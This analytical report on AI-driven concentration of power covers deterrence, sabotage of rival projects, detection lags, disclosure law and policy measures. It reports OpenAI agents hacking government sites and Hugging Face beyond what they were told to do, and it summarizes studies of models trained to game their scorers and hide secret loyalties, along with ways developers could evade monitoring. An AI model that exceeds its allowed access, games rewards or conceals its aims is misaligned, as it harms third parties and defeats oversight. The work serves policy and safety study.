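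Many predictions of total dominance depend on an AI lead becoming a decisive military advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that whoever first builds superintelligence could cheaply disable everyone else's defences. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and a proponent of the doctrine, expects the advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare a state that alone has superintelligence with the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Their comparison omits that Cortés also had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies and that smallpox weakened the Aztecs.

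A state with nuclear weapons can deter a war it could not win, as long as it has a believable chance of destroying a few of the attacker's cities. To remove that chance, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every missile, bomber and submarine, or block the orders to use them, and then intercept whatever survived. The table gives the chance that no warhead from an arsenal of 1,000 reaches its target, assuming interceptors succeed or fail independently. Russia and the United States each deploy more than 1,000 warheads.

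| Warheads destroyed before launch | Warheads launched | No hits if the defence stops 90% | No hits if the defence stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | practically 0% | 13% |
| 95% | 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 99% | 10 | 35% | 90% |

Even an attacker that destroyed 99 per cent of the arsenal on the ground and stopped 99 per cent of the rest would have a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. Real failures would be correlated, so one unfamiliar decoy might fool every interceptor, or one hidden flaw might disable every missile. As in a coup, the attacker could not rehearse and would have to trust its AI to succeed the first time.

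Hacking is the fastest way to disable a rival's nuclear arsenal, because it needs no factories. But some arsenals have safeguards that don't depend on a network. British missile submarines carry handwritten letters from the prime minister that tell the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Better sensors might eventually reveal submarines, and AI might persuade or deceive the officers who give orders, but these are separate problems, and an attacker would have to solve nearly all of them at once. A state that saw the danger coming could also build more warheads, spread them out or plan to launch at the first warning. Those measures would help preserve deterrence but make accidental nuclear war more likely.

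Weapons also take time to build, and faster AI research does not shorten that time by the same factor. Suppose two countries have equal industries, and each begins to double its output of military robots at regular intervals once its AI is good enough. One starts three months before the other. Once both are growing, the leader's output is about 1.4 times its rival's if output doubles every six months, and eight times if it doubles every month. So the same AI lead could produce a modest military advantage or an overwhelming one, depending on how quickly factories can expand. Doubling factory capacity today takes far longer than a month, and mines, power stations and chip plants would have to expand too.

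Countries without nuclear weapons have less protection. A leader with a few months of exclusive access to excellent cyberweapons and drones could threaten most of the world's governments without having to overcome a nuclear deterrent. Nuclear weapons also do not prevent a leader from outgrowing its rivals. It could leave their arsenals alone while its economy became ten times as large as theirs, and then offer them terms they would have little choice but to accept. Either course would give it great power over others, but rivals that kept their deterrents could still resist the most extreme demands.

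All this applies mainly to states, since a company would first have to deal with its own government. Amadori and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a state that won an AI race would remain stable internally, so global dominance might be followed by a domestic struggle over who controlled the AI.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States that fall behind in AI might act before the leader can neutralise their nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and could move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to bombing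 data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already roughly in this position, and they want governments to make it more stable by spelling out the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

The reasoning is simple. Let D be the harm a state expects if its rival gains dominance, p the chance that the rival's project would achieve it, q the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and C the cost of the attack, including retaliation. The state has reason to attack if

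p × q × D > C.

D could include the end of the state's independence, so even a small p might justify an attack. A rival that understands this has a reason to slow down or accept inspections. But each side has to estimate all four quantities, and the rival has to believe the estimates would lead to an attack.

Critics doubt that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is comparable to nuclear deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that MAIM rests on preventive attack, whereas nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake, but a state that practised MAIM would have to strike a nuclear-armed rival based on what its spies believed about a computer program. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focuses on the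 need for a red line that both sides can recognise. Self-improving AI is a poor red line because it is difficult to observe and may leave too little time to respond.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives a rough idea of what a cyberattack might achieve. In July, its own AI agents compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. After it restricted its new Astra model in August, the computing power it gave to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59 per cent in a week, but about 85 per cent of the lost work moved to other models. A company whose project is sabotaged may therefore be able to keep using its chips on other projects.

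A two-week delay removes less than a sixth of a three-month lead, so a rival would need repeated attacks or a very destructive one to erase it. During an intelligence explosion, each attack would set the leader back further, since two weeks of work at ten times today's pace equals 20 weeks at today's pace. But the leader would also have better AI to defend its computers. Sabotage is therefore most likely to succeed before the leader has pulled far ahead, when the evidence of danger is weakest and governments would find it hardest to justify risking a war.

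Bombing data centres would do more lasting damage, but it would also give the other side a strong reason to hide its remaining ones and build new ones underground or in allied countries. If mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) worked, several states would keep powerful AI and none would dominate the rest. MAIM would not stop a national leader from using that AI against their own public, and the constant threat of sabotage would give each government a reason to restrict its best systems to a few trusted people.

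## Whether outsiders would notice in time

A state can sabotage a rival's AI project, and a government can break up a dangerous company, only if it knows what the project or company can do. Outsiders have learned most of what they know about AI from products they can buy and test. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that they may lose this source of information. It argues that companies will gain more and more from keeping their best systems internal, so power could build up before anyone outside knew of it.

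### Why a company might keep its best AI to itself

Developers have two incentives to keep an advanced model to themselves. First, AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most expensive workers, so a model that could do their work might be worth more inside the company than customers would ever pay for it. Second, rivals can study a released model and use it in their own work, so a company that expects whoever reaches human-level AI first to take the whole market has a reason to hide the model and the fact that it exists.

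Stix and colleagues admit that public evidence for the trend was limited. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. Both companies only delayed selling their models, because they needed the revenue to pay for chips. A company would withhold a model for good only if using its AI were more profitable than selling it, and no leading developer has reached that point.

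In the scenario that worries Stix and colleagues most, a chief executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a new AI system. They use it to automate research, and most of the progress comes from better software, so the company never places the huge orders for chips or electricity that might alert outsiders. The group may begin with harmless aims and drift towards using the system to persuade, predict and outmanoeuvre other people. Corporate wrongdoing normally takes many employees and leaves a paper trail, but here AI does the work those employees would have done. The scenario can end in any of the coups that Forethought describes.

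Stix and colleagues illustrate the speed with an example in which better methods normally cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, and internal AI lets a company cut it to a ninth. Since 9 = 3², the company makes two years of ordinary progress in one. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it is a doubling, which is close to METR's estimate of the overall speed-up at Anthropic.

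The claim that outsiders would see nothing is weaker for larger speed-ups. If research also needs experiments, as in Cotra's model, a company that wants to go ten times as fast will want many more chips, which outsiders could detect. An intelligence explosion entirely in software would be the hardest kind to detect, but researchers also disagree most about whether that kind is possible.

### The lag inequality

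Let d be the detection lag, c the time that authorities need to decide on a response, i the time they need to implement it, and w the time from the first dangerous capability to entrenchment. A response works only if

d + c + i < w.

Here is a hypothetical example with invented numbers. On day 0, a company's AI becomes capable enough that, unless someone intervenes, its owner will irreversibly control the government after 365 days. The authorities need 90 days to decide what to do and then another 180 days to do it. If the company releases the system, independent testers discover the danger within 30 days. If the company keeps it internal, outsiders find out after 180 days, which is about as long as OpenAI waited to release GPT-4.

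| | Detection | Decision | Implementation | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System released | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 300 days | 65 days to spare |
| System kept internal | 180 days | 90 days | 180 days | 450 days | 85 days too late |

The longest detection lag that would still leave these authorities time to act is just under 95 days. Secrecy might also slow their decision, since officials who have heard only rumours must first establish the facts.

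Faster detection would not always be enough. If AI progress were twice as fast and entrenchment took only half a year, the response would fail even if the authorities learned of the danger on day 0, because deciding and implementing take 270 days. Gradual disempowerment might take decades, in which case a few months of secrecy would hardly matter. Secrecy makes the most difference if entrenchment takes about a year or two, but nobody knows how long it would take.

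### How long discovery took in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 give real figures for d. That summer, OpenAI's agents used the internet in ways the company had not intended. *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) reports that the sites belonged to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and the Commerce Department. Both agencies said the agents had exposed no private data.

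In the best-documented case, AI agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education website on 17 June, including a crude and unsuccessful attempt at hacking. They were apparently looking up school statistics to answer a question from a standard test of web search, so it is unlikely that anyone had told them to hack anything. Outside researchers pieced this together from a public web archive and told the department on 25 September, 100 days later. They give their evidence in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI research lab Transluce. The department found no effect on its systems.

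Cable and colleagues also found failed hacking attempts against Canada's national archives, but they do not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of the break-in in August and told the government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox. Days later, it published a list of incidents that omitted the case.

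Accounts differ on who discovered the American incidents. Görgen, a critic of the companies, credits Transluce. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that OpenAI found the SEC and Census Bureau activity in its own continuing review, and that Transluce gave it new details. In both accounts, OpenAI did not notice the incidents when they happened.

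The companies handled the December findings about encryption differently, telling the government first. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had "promptly" told the US government. The statement doesn't give the dates of discovery, so outsiders can't calculate how long the government waited to be told. The public clearly waited longer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials and developers had been talking since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress in the relevant mathematics. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, issued its public warning on 2 December.

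| Event | Who found out later | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the US Education Department, 17 June | The department | 100 days |
| First attempt against Canada's archives, 28 May | The public | 125 days |
| Medicare intrusion, June | OpenAI | 32 to 91 days |
| Medicare intrusion, June | The Australian government | 72 to 101 days |
| Private talks on encryption, begun in summer | The public | At least 71 days |

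The ranges reflect dates known only to the month or season. Most of these lags are close to or above the 95 days the authorities in the example could tolerate.

A plot to seize power could take longer to discover, because the plotters would hide it, whereas these agents left records on other people's computers. A company that sensibly cut its agents off from the internet would also remove the kind of evidence that Transluce used. But officials may have paid these incidents little attention because they did very little harm. They would probably investigate sooner if somebody were taking over factories or military networks.

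The encryption case also shows how long implementation can take. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to safer encryption in the first half of 2027. That could be almost seven months after their statement, even though they know more about the weaknesses than anyone else. They had originally expected the move to take several years.

### Hidden abilities

Outsiders can measure a released model's abilities within days, but they depend on the developer to assess an internal one. For example, Anthropic gave METR unusually extensive access by industry standards, but it redacted much of the team's evidence and could have refused access.

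In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised safety policies that focus on testing models just before release. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. For AI, these tests come too late if employees have already spent months using a model that could help them seize power, or if a spy has stolen it. METR wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before they use a model widely inside the company, and to forecast those abilities before training it.

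The American government sees more than the public does. VandeHei writes that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told officials about their progress towards breaking encryption. The NSA also examines unreleased models, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime. So the government can know about an ability for months before the public does, at least while the developer is willing to cooperate.

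Voluntary promises to publish have been less dependable. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on the danger of losing control of its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had already released the models in question, so outsiders knew they existed and could notice that the assessments were missing.

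### Hidden loyalties

Even someone with full use of a model may not be able to tell whom it serves. The most relevant evidence comes from experiments in which researchers build a model with a hidden aim and ask others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to its weights and training data identified the aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, did not.

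Bricken, Wang and colleagues later gave the same task to AI investigators in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). A single investigator found the hidden aim 13 per cent of the time. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised the rate to 42 per cent. AI investigators are cheap enough for a company to run on every new model, unlike teams of human experts.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. Its 56 models cover 14 kinds, including loyalty to a particular country, and do not disclose them when asked. Success in uncovering a behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had instilled it. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but did not help an AI investigator identify the behaviour.

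These results are encouraging for audits with full access and discouraging for outside audits. They probably overstate how well a real audit would do, since the investigators knew there was something to find and the people who built the models wanted to learn from the exercise. An executive who had installed a secret loyalty would also control what the auditors saw. The experiments used models that human researchers understood fairly well, while Forethought worries about systems far more capable than any auditor's own AI.

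An unreliable audit can still be useful, because an executive who thought there was a 42 per cent chance of being exposed and imprisoned might be deterred. For this to work, the auditors must have the weights and the training data, and the executive must not be able to choose lax auditors.

### Hidden projects and stocks of chips

A large data centre is much harder to hide than a model's loyalty, because it uses so much electricity. An H100 chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 needs about 140 megawatts, as much as 117,000 average American homes. A cluster of 10,000 needs 14 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial area. Barnett thinks a leading model may need either number of chips, so power use would expose a project with 100,000 much more easily than one with 10,000.

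Satellites can find large sites too. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub combines satellite images with building permits and company announcements, and estimates a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. When it opened in November 2025, it covered about 15 per cent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. A small research group did this with public information, and an intelligence agency could do far more. But the owners had announced most of these sites, so the project has not tested whether anyone could find one that a government wanted to hide.

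Supply records should help outsiders track advanced chips, because so few companies make them, but the records have large gaps. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many chips would be more than enough for a leading training run, though the smuggled chips went to many different buyers. The wide range is a sign of how poorly outsiders can follow chips after their first sale.

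Research on audits and on monitoring data centres also finds that a determined developer who prepares for inspection can make detection considerably harder.

States have kept enormous projects from the public before. Most Americans learned of the Manhattan Project only in August 1945, despite the size of its workforce. Soviet spies had been reporting on it for years. Rival governments might similarly learn of a secret national AI project long before the country's own citizens did, though those citizens would have the most to fear from a coup.

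Satellite images, power records and sales records are best at revealing projects that need new buildings. They reveal much less about a company that already owns large data centres, because its buildings and electricity bills look the same whether it uses its chips to answer customers' questions or to design a secretly loyal successor AI. Companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google already own a large part of the world's AI computing capacity, so they could run such a project without hiding any chips. Only someone with access to the company's internal records could tell what the chips were being used for.

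### What the law requires companies to disclose

Many laws on AI impose duties on whoever "deploys" a system. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and concluded that in most cases the word could cover internal use. Three bills in the US Congress and one in Vermont define a deployer as someone who operates AI for internal use or, in one case, "for the entity itself". Colorado's AI Act defines "deploy" as using a high-risk system. The EU's AI Act applies to systems that a provider puts into service "for own use".

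This was a weaker foundation than one might expect from the number of texts. Only the EU's act and two Colorado laws were in force or enacted at the time. The rest were proposals, one of which Virginia's governor had just vetoed. Several also deal mainly with matters such as discrimination in hiring, so even if they covered internal use, no one would learn through them that a company had automated its research. Stix and colleagues did not advocate stretching the definitions.

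California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took another approach five months later. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but has separate rules for internal use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months.

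| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | AI Act, with fines for general-purpose models possible since August 2026 |
| Internal use | Published framework and regular summaries to the state | Framework similar to California's | Largely exempt if the use is purely internal |
| Reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
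| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on serious safety risks | Relies on the state's general labour law | Protects people who report breaches of the act |

Illinois has passed a law of this kind as well, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes in comparing the three American states.

The European exemption matters most for hidden power. Under the act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the duties on general-purpose models should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model it intended to sell in Europe crossed a computing threshold, but it could argue that a model it never intended to sell was exempt. The Commission could reply that a model that does the research for the company's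 next product is essential to that product. No court has settled the question.

A reporting deadline begins only when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has happened. If OpenAI took two months to learn of the Medicare intrusion, a 72-hour rule would have shortened only the time between discovery and reporting.

The definition of an incident can also exclude the events outsiders most want to know about. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but injured nobody. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the attack and that state senator Scott Wiener considers the narrower law a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California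 to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

California's AI reporting law almost entirely omits power concentration. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through listed causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. A chief executive who took sole control of a company's best model, or trained it to obey nobody else, would not obviously meet that definition, so the law would not clearly require anyone to report it.

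### Employees as a warning system

If the law does not require a company to disclose a problem, outsiders may learn of it only from employees. California protects employees who report a substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who found signs of a secret loyalty in a model while fixing a product would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of lawbreaking, and it might not be clear that anyone had broken a law.

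On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers rejected this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni also co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

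Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing the communications. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But whichever side is right, the case exposes a gap in California's statute, which does not list independent evaluators among the people to whom an employee may safely report. The three researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, the next problem inside OpenAI may take longer to detect.

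Automation will weaken this warning system further. When AI does a company's research in place of thousands of employees who might object, only a handful of people may know what the AI is doing.

### Reasons for secrecy, and disclosure to a few people

Developers have good reasons not to tell everyone what their models can do. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work on encryption. Publishing the methods could also have helped criminals attack banks and hospitals before those institutions could upgrade. News of a breakthrough can also intensify a race by convincing rivals that they are falling behind. This is one reason Stix and colleagues would give the general public very little information about internal systems.

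A warning can itself cause harm. Before the joint statement, seemingly contradictory announcements from the government and the industry left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an American official reassuring people that they did not have to hoard food.

Most of these reasons apply much more to the details of a method or to the model's weights than to the fact that an ability exists. METR compares the problem to software flaws, which researchers usually report to the people who can fix them before telling everyone else. It accepts that transparency can conflict with security, but wants developers to publish their rules for disclosing dangerous abilities and to give employees much stronger protection if the company breaks those rules.

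Stix and colleagues propose different disclosures for different audiences:

- Employees who use an internal system would receive a description of its abilities and the rules on who may use it and for what.
- A government agency would receive the same documents before internal use begins, along with the results of tests for dangerous abilities, the company's argument that the system is safe, and a joint plan for emergencies.
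- The public would learn only in outline what safeguards exist.

An oversight board of independent experts or government officials would decide whether the company could use each new system internally and would share the information. Control this early has precedents in American law, which requires a permit to test many new pesticides before sale and registration merely to possess certain dangerous microbes.

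The rules on who may use a system are the most valuable of these documents for preventing a power grab, because they could reveal that a chief executive had exclusive access. The proposal's main weakness is that it relies on the company. The company appoints any outside experts on the board, and an executive planning a coup could mislead them or leave the most important system off the list. Stix and colleagues hope that companies will cooperate in return for help with security and access to energy, but this may persuade only honest companies.

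The United States now has some disclosure to a limited audience. The NSA sees some unreleased models, and VandeHei considers the handling of the encryption findings smart and proactive. Outside auditors will also examine leading companies' internal controls under an accord the companies signed at the White House on 29 September. But Görgen points out that the auditors report to each company's own board and that no public authority receives their findings.

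This arrangement protects reasonably well against theft and against a company acting alone. It offers little protection against a president working with a company, one of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimate, because the people receiving the secrets would answer to the president. Congressional committees that already handle classified intelligence could receive the same information, but they would struggle to check it. According to VandeHei, the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models, so the committees would depend on an agency they are supposed to oversee.

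## Which policy measures work at which stage

Most measures officials could use to stop a dangerous concentration of power become less effective as AI advances. How well they work depends mainly on whether AI has automated AI research, whether governments and armed forces rely on AI, and whether one group already dominates.

These stages can overlap. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled, which suggests that automation is well under way there, but in Epoch AI's test, AI could not yet complete a research project as well as people can. The Pentagon already buys leading models.

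The table gives rough judgements for the first three stages. Once one group dominates, every measure in it depends on that group's consent.

| Measure | Before AI automates research | While AI automates research | After governments and armies rely on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute threshold | Works, but erodes | Erodes faster | Mostly too late |
| Chip tracking | Works, and is easiest to start | Works if already in place | Works if the trackers are independent of the ruler |
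| Audits and security inside developers | Work | Matter most, but need strong AI auditors | Too late for systems already in use |
| Limits on military command | Easy to adopt | Last good time to adopt | Work only if built in |
| Antitrust | Slow but useful | Usually too slow | Weak against a supplier the state needs |
| Liability | Works for ordinary harms | Weak against secret internal use | Weak against the state |
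| Procurement terms | Strong | Strong | Weaken as dependence grows |
| Export controls | Slow foreign rivals | Slow foreign rivals most | Weaken as rivals build their own chips |
| International verification | Technically easiest, politically hard | Harder | Hardest, because of military sites |

### Before AI automates AI research

Most AI rules apply late in a system's life. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites an MIT mapping project which found that regulators concentrate on deployment, operation and monitoring. By then, developers have already made design choices that may be difficult to undo. Building a secret loyalty into a system is one such choice, so a rule that first applies when a product reaches customers would come too late to prevent it.

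In an August 2026 paper, Barnett describes what governments would need to do much earlier if they wanted to restrain AI. The paper builds on a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, for an international agreement to restrict AI development. Governments would ban training runs above a computing threshold and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory onwards and restrict research that lets smaller training runs produce more capable models. Rival states would check one another's compliance.

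People could keep using existing AI systems, because Barnett does not consider them "catastrophically dangerous". The term covers any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build another model that could, or be modified to do either.

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to impose such a regime. Five are almost impossible to reverse, six are difficult, and four are reversible.

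| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Developers or states fooling the monitoring equipment |
| Training threshold | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI, or models that improve when they run for longer | Training spread across many small clusters; failure of research restrictions | |
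| Dangerous models | Development of one; release or theft of one; release of one that can survive without human help | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; states refusing inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

The hardware measures come first because the rest of the regime depends on knowing where the chips are. Smuggling already makes chips difficult to track, and governments might make it harder by stockpiling them before a ban or refusing inspections of military data centres.

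Developers could get around a threshold by spreading a training run across many permitted clusters connected by the internet. Governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but a capable developer might disguise the traffic.

The third group of measures, for use after someone has trained a dangerous model, is the most serious. Governments must then control everyone who could run the model, and running it may take only a few chips. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

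Politics could block restraint even if the technology still allowed it. Companies and armies will have more to lose from restraint as they grow more dependent on AI, and a war between the United States and China could end the talks that any joint regime would need.

The pathways reinforce one another. Eight of the 15, including algorithmic progress, untracked chips and a state's refusal to admit inspectors, can lead directly to a dangerous model. If that model can do AI research, restrictions on human researchers become much less effective, and algorithmic progress continues.

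Even a failure that is easy to reverse can do permanent damage. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind in a day, but if it trained a dangerous model in the meantime, its rivals can never be sure that it has deleted every copy.

Barnett's analysis is about restraining dangerous AI in general, and only some of it applies to power concentration. Chip tracking could expose a large secret project, whoever ran it. Companies' political influence and society's dependence on AI would obstruct action against a power grab as much as against a dangerous model. It would also be hard to ensure that every copy of a secretly loyal model was deleted, since an executive could hide one.

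Barnett rates the public release of a model among the worst outcomes because nobody can recall the model, but release would also end the developer's exclusive access to it. The paper also treats governments as the ones who impose restraint, but a head of government might need to be restrained. Such a leader could use a national system of monitored data centres to decide who was allowed to have powerful AI.

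**How long a threshold lasts.** Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 1,000 times as much computation as the largest unmonitored cluster can supply. If algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed g-fold every year, the margin disappears after t years, when gᵗ = 1,000. So

t = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(g).

Barnett's range for g is 3 to 60. The margin shrinks faster if the largest unmonitored cluster also grows. If its computing power doubles every year, 2g replaces g in the formula.

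| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Margin lasts if unmonitored clusters stay the same size | Margin lasts if the largest one doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 3.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |

Preventing that growth gains almost two and a half years at the slow rate of algorithmic progress but only about three months at the fast one. Hardware controls are therefore most useful if algorithmic progress is slow. If it is fast, governments would have to slow the research itself, which is much harder to police.

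A government could also lower the limit on unmonitored clusters. A tenfold cut adds 2.1 years at the slow rate and less than seven months at the fast one. Each further cut brings more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection. Barnett expects the approach to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip is ever enough to train a dangerous model.

Current legal thresholds have the same weakness. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. At the middle rate in the table, training an equally capable model would take only 10²² operations three years later. The European Commission can change the threshold, but it would have to do so repeatedly.

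This erosion matters less for power concentration than for dangerous models in general. A threshold stops catching small developers first, but the companies best placed to seize power own the largest clusters and will probably keep exceeding it. The threshold would still identify these companies, but it would reveal little about how they use their models internally.

**Chips and export controls.** Barnett wants new AI chips to report their location securely and to stop working if they cannot. Governments would limit small buyers' direct purchases and encourage them to rent computing power from cloud companies instead, so that the chips stay in a few large buildings. They would also fund monitoring that can distinguish training from ordinary use without exposing everything a customer does. Such monitoring exists only as early prototypes, and it would have to withstand attacks by states.

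These measures would cost relatively little now, but renting makes customers dependent on the handful of large technology companies that already control most of the world's AI computing capacity and can cut off access overnight. If governments adopt this recommendation, they should also require cloud companies to serve all customers, including competitors, on equal terms.

Export controls slow foreign rivals, so they could reduce the risk that an autocracy overtakes the democracies, one of the two largest routes to concentrated power in nonplus's estimate. But they do not constrain an American company or president, and may add to the lead of both. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that the United States restricts adversaries' access to advanced computing while its domestic rules fail to address catastrophic risks from the same capabilities.

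A government can also easily abandon the controls. In April 2025, the United States required Nvidia to obtain a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. By July it had told the company that it would grant the licences, and in December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Tightening the rules again would not recover the chips that Nvidia had already delivered.

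Controls on the machines that make chips will probably remain effective for longer, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett proposes selling these machines only to countries likely to accept inspections later.

### International verification after the 2026 talks

No country will hold back on AI for long unless it can check that its rivals are doing the same. Barnett offers the START treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Missiles are easier to verify than AI, however, because inspectors can count them and watch them being destroyed. If monitoring equipment proved untrustworthy, states might have to switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which would sacrifice the economic benefits of AI.

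No agreement between governments in 2026 comes close to this. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

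The incident channel resembles a nuclear hotline, but it has no public rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that officials have not said publicly who will staff it or what should happen after an alert. Each government would also decide what to disclose. The channel could therefore help with an accident that both sides want to contain, but a government would be unlikely to use it to report its own attempt at dominance.

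Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would help prepare for verification, because inspectors need to agree on what counts as dangerous. But it would not give either country the right to test the other's models.

After Trump and Xi met, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

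Even if both countries kept this promise, it would offer little protection against a coup. A president who personally commanded every armed drone would satisfy a rule that a human must be involved. To prevent a seizure of power, the rule would have to require several humans who could refuse.

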